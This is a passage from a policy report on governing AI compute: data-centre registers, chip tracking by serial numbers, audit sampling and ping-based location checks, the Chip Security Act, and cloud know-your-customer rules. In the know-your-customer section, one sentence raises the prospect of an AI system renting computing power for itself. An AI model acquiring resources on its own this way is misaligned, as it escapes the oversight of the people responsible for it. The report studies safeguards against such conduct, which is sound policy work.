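The United States briefly had a reporting duty designed for AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They would have to give its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the order covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. In H100s at their 8-bit speed, this is

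10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips.

The order didn't specify how many bits each number in the calculations should have. With 16-bit numbers, the threshold would be about 101,000 chips. Even the lower figure is 67 times the capacity that a data centre may now supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

Developers separately had to report training models with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 40,000 H100s was exempt from reporting, yet at 40% of its rated speed it could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A developer could therefore have had to report a model trained on a cluster that nobody had to report. Officials could still check declarations of models and clusters against each other. If a developer reported a model that its known clusters could not have trained in the time, officials could ask what other hardware it had used.

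BIS proposed detailed rules in September 2024, including a requirement for quarterly reports, but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on developers but do not create a register of data centres.

### The energy agency and the Bitcoin miners

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has tried to survey large computing sites since early 2024, starting with Bitcoin miners. It had estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity, a range too wide to be much use for grid planning. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and winter demand could strain power supplies. This approval let it skip the usual public comment period.

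The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in February. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the emergency approval was unjustified. EIA settled within days, agreeing to end the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received and seek comments before trying again.

The miners won on procedural grounds, and the settlement left the agency's power to run mandatory surveys intact. But ordinary procedure is slow, and when EIA returned to the subject in March 2026, it used voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a mandatory annual survey, EIA (2026) explained that the quicker type of approval it was using required answers to be voluntary. EIA (2026) identified 196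 companies running data centres in the pilot areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The pilots covered electricity use, cooling, server metrics and on-site power generation, and the agency planned a second group in at least three more states.

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, with about 1,400 respondents. One megawatt is enough for about 780 H100s, close to the threshold in the November rule on remote access. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice does not list the questions and leaves open whether answers would be mandatory. If EIA runs the survey in 2027 as planned, it will have taken three years to replace the survey it abandoned.

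An AI regulator could not freely use the answers companies give EIA. EIA would collect them under a federal confidentiality law for statistics, which generally bars agencies from using identifiable answers for other purposes, including enforcement. The law gives companies a reason to answer honestly, but it could also prevent EIA from telling BIS about a suspicious site.

Utilities may soon provide a second list. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the electricity industry. It also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a plan for utilities to keep a register of large loads, covering customers that use 50 megawatts or more. At Abilene's ratio of two kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts would run about 25,000 chips. A utility has little reason to hide a customer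 it bills every month, so these records would be good evidence of completeness. They could still miss a site that generates its own power, as xAI does in Southaven.

### Norway and Malaysia

Norway has required data centre operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. When ministers presented the plan in 2024, they said operators would have to declare who owns and manages each site and what kinds of digital service it provides. They wanted to be able to turn away projects Norway had no use for, particularly Bitcoin mining. In 2025 the government proposed a temporary ban on new data centres for the kind of mining that uses the most power.

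A data centre's declared type of service is more useful to an AI regulator than its reported water use. If an operator registers as a web host and an inspector finds racks of AI chips, the entry is wrong. But a broad category such as "cloud services" could truthfully describe both a local bank's backups and a frontier training run.

According to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Malaysia is considering a law that would require companies applying to build data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) they are bringing into the country. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, who described the requirement on 12 November, wants to make sure that restricted chips stay in Malaysia for domestic use.

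This would fill a gap in the country's records. Malaysia licenses exports of American AI chips but not imports, so officials can count authorised departures more easily than arrivals. With both figures they could draw up a balance for each operator, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − scrapped chips.

If an operator starts with no chips, brings in 10,000, exports 500 with permits and scraps 100, an inspector should find 9,400. If the inspector finds only 9,000, the operator has to explain the missing 400. Nvidia's inventory at Megaspeed was a check of this kind, except that a supplier carried it out on its own customer.

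Existing law may give officials little to work with. Johari said he couldn't see which law they would use to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

The proposal is still vague. Johari spoke of companies planning to build data centres, so the proposal may not cover those already operating. A count of chips brought into the country also wouldn't show who rents them, so it would be little help in enforcing the November rule on remote access.

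### What a form for AI would need

Energy policy has shaped most of these schemes, as the table shows. The H100 figures assume 8-bit speed and leave out cooling.

| Scheme | Threshold | Approximate H100s | AI chips | Customers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kilowatts | 390 | Not reported | Not reported | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 | Total computing power | Not reported | Revoked |
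| US Form EIA-872 | 1 megawatt | 780 | Not announced | Not announced | Proposed |
| Malaysia's law | Not announced | Not announced | Number of GPUs | Not announced | Under consideration |

Energy figures alone can't separate an AI cluster from an ordinary data centre. A building with 20 megawatts of equipment might hold 15,700 H100s or none. A form designed for AI would need to cover:

- the number and model of AI chips, from which officials could calculate total processing performance
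- the owner of the chips, if this is not the operator of the building
- fast network links to other sites, since several buildings may work as one cluster
- each customer renting more than a set amount of computing, and its ultimate parent
- all sources of power, including generators on site
- the largest training run in the period, in total operations

Operators would also have to report large changes within weeks, because an annual report could arrive after a training run had finished. Officials would need the power to inspect data centres and to penalise operators for false answers.

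Energy data would still help check the other answers. Ten thousand H100s in standard servers draw at most about 13 megawatts. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s but its computing equipment draws 30 megawatts, the building contains other computing equipment as well. Similarly, 10,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. An operator that reported a run of 10^26 operations on those chips in that time would have made a mistake or used other chips as well.

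In *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov (2026) proposes that AI data centres report separately on training and on running finished models. Maksimov wants this for grid planning, because the two put different demands on the power supply, but the same split would help a safety regulator. Operators that rent out their data centres would find it hard to report the split accurately, because they may not know what their customers are doing.

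The paperwork would cost little compared with the data centre itself. EIA expects its new form to take about 8.7 hours to complete, at a cost of roughly $830. Even if an AI form took ten times as long, it would cost about $8,300 a year, whereas a data centre costs around $40 million per megawatt, including its chips.

### Objections and replies

Companies treat many of these details as trade secrets. A competitor that knew how many chips a developer had, and when they arrived, could make a good guess at the timing of the developer's next model. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators in which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Maksimov proposes that the government collect detailed figures but anonymise and combine them before publication, as the EU does.

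Keeping a register confidential protects the companies, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a site is missing from it. A government could instead publish the name, operator and municipality of each data centre and keep details of the chips and customers confidential. Journalists, neighbours and satellite analysts could then compare the list with what they see, and the operator would reveal little that a passer-by couldn't find out.

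A confidential register might still leak, and a list of every large cluster, with its chips and tenants, would be useful to a spy or saboteur. The chip and tenant details are the main concern, since the largest sites are easy to find anyway. Officials could leave customer records with the operators and demand them when needed, so that one theft wouldn't expose the whole industry's customers. But they would then find it harder to spot a developer renting modest amounts from many providers.

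Any threshold gives operators a reason to stay just below it. Executive Order 14110 was especially easy to avoid this way because it counted only machines in a single data centre, so two buildings with 30,000 H100s each would both have been exempt. The simplest fix is to add together all the sites that one company owns or that a fast network connects, as the remote access rule does for linked data centres. A low threshold also makes splitting harder. To assemble 50,500 H100s in sites below the EU's limit, a developer would need about 130 buildings and would have to train across the slow links between them. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit, prohibiting more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Two servers reach that limit, so it would also cover universities and small companies. That may make sense under a worldwide cap on training, but it would be excessive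 for a register that a government uses only to locate large clusters.

Honest operators may also fear what the government will do with the list, as Kazakhstan's registered Bitcoin miners had reason to. Registration needs to bring operators some benefit, or at least be a condition for something they need, such as a grid connection or permission to import chips.

The hardest problem is a data centre in a country with no register. European and American registers don't cover it, and the developer may have chosen the country for that reason. A government can require its own companies to declare their foreign sites, including computing they rent, but it can require this of foreign companies only if they need something from it, such as chips. The United States already attaches reporting conditions to chip licences in the Gulf, and it could require the same declarations wherever its export rules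 apply. A company using Chinese chips in a country with no register would have no duty to declare its data centre, so officials would have to find it by other means.

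## Tracking chips from factory to rack

A data centre in a country with no register still needs chips, and nearly all of the best ones come from TSMC's plants. If officials recorded each chip at the factory and followed it from buyer to buyer, they could often tell which country the chip was in without first finding the data centre.

Chips are well suited to tracking because few companies make them, they are expensive, and they can be counted. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, so even $50 of tracking per chip would add less than 0.2% to the cost. Each chip has its own serial number, so inspectors can count chips rather than weigh material and allow for measurement error, as nuclear inspectors must with uranium. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips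 to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

Companies have tracked chips before, but in smaller numbers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees watched over a production run at the factory, travelled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is too expensive for millions of chips.

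### The chain of custody

A chain of custody records who is responsible for an item at each stage of its life. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest recorded owner responsible if a chip is diverted, which would give every company in the chain a reason to check its buyer.

Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers. Many others go to companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo, which build them into servers that usually hold eight each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that a few large distributors then supply a network of small resellers around the world. The paperwork gets worse as the chips move along this chain.

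| Step | Usual record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Production counts, serial numbers, first buyer | The company holds it privately |
| Server builder | Chips in each server, invoices, shipping papers | The buyer may be a distributor |
| Distributor or reseller | Invoices, air waybills, end-user statements | Small firms in many countries; documents can be false |
| Data centre | Delivery reports, inventory logs | Most operators don't have to send them to BIS |
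| Resale | A private invoice | The maker may never hear of the sale |
| Disposal | A recycler's certificate, if there is one | A chip scrapped on paper may still work |

American officials often lose track of chips after the first or second sale. A US export filing covers goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't generate one. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" of the plan. The reseller is still bound by American rules, but investigating a small company abroad usually requires help from its government. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

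Records inside the data centre would help most, but the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception is a programme BIS set up in 2024 for approved foreign data centres, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

Disposal matters because chips wear out. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would legitimately remove about 450 a year. Unless somebody confirms that the old chips no longer work, officials have to either accept that a few hundred chips are missing without explanation or investigate every one.

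Investigators can sometimes track a shipment directly. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The devices work while the chips are switched off in a crate, but officials only place them in shipments they already suspect.

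### A register of serial numbers

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and owners would update it after every sale or move. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run one. Officials could look for contradictions, such as the same serial number at two sites, or a buyer with more chips than its building can hold, as alleged in the Super Micro case.

Chip location records are hardest to keep up to date when chips are resold. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each seller were responsible only for its own customers, a chip could disappear after the third sale without anyone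 noticing.

The register would still contain only what owners reported. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that some would turn up in a sample.

Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit of the register in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline leaves little time to retrieve a chip from another country, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET considered inspections by mail and judged them insufficiently secure. The disagreement probably depends on how well embassy staff could recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number, since Avellar and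 Grunewald acknowledge both risks.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

An on-site inspector doesn't need to count every chip. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips registered at a site is missing. The inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the register and asks the operator to show each chip. The chance that all of them are there is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so to find at least one gap with 95% confidence the inspector needs

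(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

If 1% of the chips are missing, *n* is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Share missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% | 7 |

The size of the site hardly matters, so 299 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or 100,000. The last row matches the disputed gap at Megaspeed, 50,000 chips out of 136,000. If that many had really been absent, an inspector with a full list of serial numbers would probably have found a gap after seven checks, though not the reason for it. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it found all the chips on site.)

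The inspector has to draw the sample from the register, because picking racks at random in the building would turn up only chips that are there.

The formula also assumes that chips go missing independently, but a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. An inspector who checks all eight chips in each of 38 servers has looked at 304 chips but made only 38 independent checks. If 1% of the servers are missing, the chance of noticing is 32%, not 95%. Checking one chip in each of 299 servers would bring it back to 95%.

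Fakes are a more serious problem. The dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment allegedly carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. If an inspector recognises only half of the replicas, the sample needed to detect a 1% shortage doubles to about 600, and if the inspector only reads stickers, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and confirming that the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and have it sign a message with its built-in cryptographic key, which a plastic replica can't do.

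An operator who knows the date of an inspection could borrow chips from another site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore recommends short-notice inspections at random times, with random samples.

BIS has too few officers to visit many sites, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports and have accredited private auditors make some of them. Live video is cheaper than a visit, and an auditor can direct an employee around the building and ask to see a particular rack or a code the auditor has just supplied. But AI can now generate convincing video in real time, and CSET found that video inspections were not secure enough.

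### What a ping can prove

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal moves at speed *v*, the distance *d* is at most

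*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds,

*d* ≤ 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres.

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment causes delays, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If signing took 8 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 200 kilometres away, but the verifier can safely subtract those 8 milliseconds only if it knows the chip can't sign faster.

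Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds from a chip registered in Malaysia. Even by radio or laser, at 300 kilometres per millisecond, the signal could travel at most 1,500 kilometres each way in that time. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and lists converting delays into distances as one of its technical difficulties.

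A slow answer proves much less. If the same chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", since a dishonest operator can add delay but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. The owner should therefore have to show that a chip is near an approved site. Officials would investigate chips that answer slowly or not at all, without assuming that they had been smuggled.

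Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could also shorten the delay by using a fast private fibre line. The line can't exceed the physical limit, but it can mislead a verifier that assumes ordinary internet speeds. For example, if the verifier assumes that signals cover only 100 kilometres per millisecond, it might take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within a 500-kilometre circle, even if the chip is 900 kilometres away on a direct line. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre removes most of this risk but makes every circle larger.

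Near a border, a large circle can cover both countries and so fail to show which one a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a 10-millisecond response to a landmark server in Hanoi would not show whether the chip was in Vietnam or China. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located a B200 chip to within 79 kilometres in an area with many landmark servers, but an older V100 only to within 298 kilometres where the nearest server was farther away. Only the first result would be precise enough to distinguish Hanoi from China. Neither could reliably distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia.

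The method also depends on keeping the private key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could use another computer to answer from an approved location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to solve this by identifying each chip from small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

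A ping can't reach a chip that is switched off, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggled chip in a data centre with no outside connection won't respond either, but the lack of a response is still useful if the chip is registered as running in Malaysia.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald report estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the software built into the chip, and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 400 H100s. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This supports CSET's recommendation to use pings as the routine check and send inspectors to follow up. But CSET also warns that policymakers have paid too little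 attention to the method's "significant shortcomings", and simulations can't show how hard smugglers would work to defeat a system that doesn't exist yet.

### What Nvidia has built and what researchers have tested

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The Tom's Hardware article *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* says this gives a rough idea of where the chips are.

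The software is optional, so an honest company can use it to find a misplaced server, but a smuggler can leave it off. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Alphabet reportedly does something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings that house them, which makes its task much easier than a regulator's.

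Researchers have also built a basic ping system for the H100. Together with the location tests on the B200 and V100, it is good evidence that the measurement works when the operator cooperates. Regulators most need evidence from a large field trial against people who are trying to hide chips, and none of this work provides it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some of these checks through the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, sponsored by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Huizenga's office.

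The Act defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Its examples include periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) adds legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the Act doesn't necessarily require pings. The law's strength would depend on that choice, because a signed statement that the chips haven't moved would add little to the end-user statements that smugglers already falsify.

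Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill of May 2025.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Require reports of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
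| Require the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until December 2030. Those are the latest dates, and the department could act sooner. It could also keep a register of the location and end user of every exported chip, but the Act does not require it to.

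The Chip Security Act is most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version of the Act for the House's bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that began with an assessment of possible mechanisms. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. In November senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting advanced chip sales to China. That made the Act's inclusion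 more likely, but it was not yet law.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, former physicist and cosponsor of the Act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

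Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is one side's memory of a private conversation. But it fits the other evidence: Nvidia has announced software that estimates location in much the same way, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, with much of it already in Nvidia's chips. "Infeasible" therefore looks too strong, and "untested" is fairer if it means that nobody has run such a system across many companies and countries against determined opponents.

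Supporters answer that the system doesn't have to be perfect. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is reasonable if smugglers have to fake each chip's location separately, but much weaker if one flaw would let them do it for every chip of the same model.

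Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches", features that would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which also defends the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. A ping measures a chip's location without disabling it. However, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. Chip makers would have better grounds to object to that bill, because a fault in the licensing system could stop lawful customers from using their chips.

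Rehman, who supports chip tracking, thinks the bill is too weak. It mentions "periodic" audits, which an operator might be able to predict, and Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice. "Periodic" doesn't rule out random dates, so the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its regulations. If it didn't, the sampling calculation would be of little use, because an operator who predicted an audit could borrow chips to replace the missing ones, and a random sample would find nothing wrong.

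### What tracking would miss

The Act would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad after the requirement takes effect. Chips already in use could need a firmware update, and an owner who obtained them illegally would have good reason not to install it. Scher and colleagues propose finding those chips through a mix of reports, inspections and intelligence, but this would be slow and incomplete. The problem should shrink over time, though. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips in use when tracking starts will provide about 9% of that capacity two years later (1 ÷ 3.3² ≈ 0.09), even if none of them wear out.

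Chips made outside the tracked supply chain will probably become more important. A register based on Nvidia's sales would not include Huawei's processors, and the US government can't make Huawei add a location check. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that American permission to sell H200 chips to China doesn't appear to be changing China's drive to build its own AI hardware. A developer could also install Chinese chips in a third country, in which case officials would need Chinese cooperation or a way to find the building itself. For now the gap is limited, because China has only about 10% of the world's AI compute.

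Tracking does not help with lawful rental, because the chips stay where they should be. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a chip in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Under ByteDance's reported plan for Malaysia, officials would not know who the customer was unless the cloud company told them, even if every serial number matched the register and every ping came back on time.

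## Customer checks by cloud providers

A cloud company needs to know whom to bill, but a customer may give a false name. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require the company to verify the customer's identity and, in some cases, report it to the government.

### What a provider can see

Cloud companies generally look at customers' code and data only with permission, for maintenance, or when the law compels them, but they still learn a lot from running the machines. The table summarises an assessment in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew on conversations with providers and their published privacy policies.

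| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by computing less efficiently |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, probably by computing less efficiently |
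| Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider therefore has good information about how much computing a customer buys and much weaker information about who the customer is.

The billing records are enough to estimate the largest training run a customer could have carried out. Multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time in seconds. For 20,000 H100s rented for 90 days and running at 40% of their rated speed, this gives

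20,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

just above California's threshold. (*Governing Through the Cloud* makes more cautious assumptions and puts the requirement at around 60,000 H100s.) The customer may have divided the time among several jobs, so the result is an upper limit for any one of them.

Patterns of use help show what kind of job a customer ran. A large training run keeps thousands of chips evenly busy for weeks, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the outside internet. In one experiment, software trained on this kind of data distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

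Even 95% accuracy may be too low for automatic reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are reportable. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs, plus about 50 of the other 990. Five out of six flags would be false alarms, so the provider would have to question customers before reporting them.

### What KYC adds

Microsoft suggested know-your-customer (KYC) checks for advanced AI in 2023, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a detailed scheme based on banking rules. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

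Under the proposal, a large customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors, and the provider would check these against government registers. The customer would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it.

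The provider would then have to report high-risk customers to the government. These might include companies on American sanctions or export control lists, companies with unexplained funding, and anyone asking for far more computing than the leading models need. Egan and Heim add that requiring a real legal entity behind each account could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

They proposed setting the threshold at about the computing used to train GPT-4, with warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of it. A customer's total use is an imperfect guide to the size of a model, since development can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. But they expected most customers to be either far below or well above the threshold, so few cases would depend on an exact count.

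*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and other researchers published the following year, proposed a larger role for providers, who would also protect models from theft and compare customers' declared uses with the usage data. Providers would keep most records themselves and release them in response to a legal demand, but regulators might require immediate reports of very large training runs.

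Checking finer details, such as which data a customer used, would require "confidential computing", which uses security features in the chip to certify a fact about a job without revealing anything else about it. In 2024, developers had not yet proved these methods in commercial use.

### The American proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to President Trump's January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

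The law firm Blank Rome describes three main elements of the Commerce Department's proposal. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run a written customer identification programme. The department could restrict access by particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal also covered audits and carried significant civil and criminal penalties.

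The identity checks had no minimum rental size, so they would have covered a foreign student renting one small server as well as a foreign laboratory renting thousands of chips. A presidential advisory committee had criticised such broad checks in 2023, arguing that they would do little against hackers, harm privacy and make American cloud services less competitive. *Governing Through the Cloud* avoids much of this criticism by limiting its scheme to frontier AI.

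The department had not finalised the proposal by March 2025, the date of the copy summarised in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then Trump had revoked Order 14110, the legal basis for the duty to report AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on Trump's own 2021 order.

### The duties in force

The current checks on AI computing come from chip export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, sets conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. An exporter that meets them gets a case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal.

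The exporter must describe to BIS the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for keeping military, intelligence and blacklisted users from accessing the chips remotely. It must also list any remote customers the buyer intends to serve that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't give undisclosed users model weights trained on the chips unless BIS agrees.

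These conditions cover the chips' output as well as who logs in to them. But they rely on a data centre in China to turn away Chinese military users and tell an American exporter about its other customers. The rule's introduction calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the regulatory text sets no minimum standard for them. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of exporters' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but this would be difficult inside China without the Chinese government's help.

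Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, an operator has to find out where a customer's management actually works, trace its parent companies to the top, and ask resellers who their own customers are. It also has to repeat the checks, because a customer may grow past the threshold or come under a Chinese parent company during the lease. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their contracts as well as their customer checks.

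An operator can't apply the headquarters test from registration papers alone. Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the rule covers it because its headquarters is in Hangzhou. A Chinese citizen could also wholly own a company that the test wouldn't cover because its headquarters and management are in Singapore. Banks usually ask which people own at least 25% of a customer, and an operator that relied on that question alone would get both cases wrong.

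Neither rule is a safety law, and neither requires a provider to report a large training run by an American or Japanese customer, however dangerous the model might be.

### What banks' experience suggests

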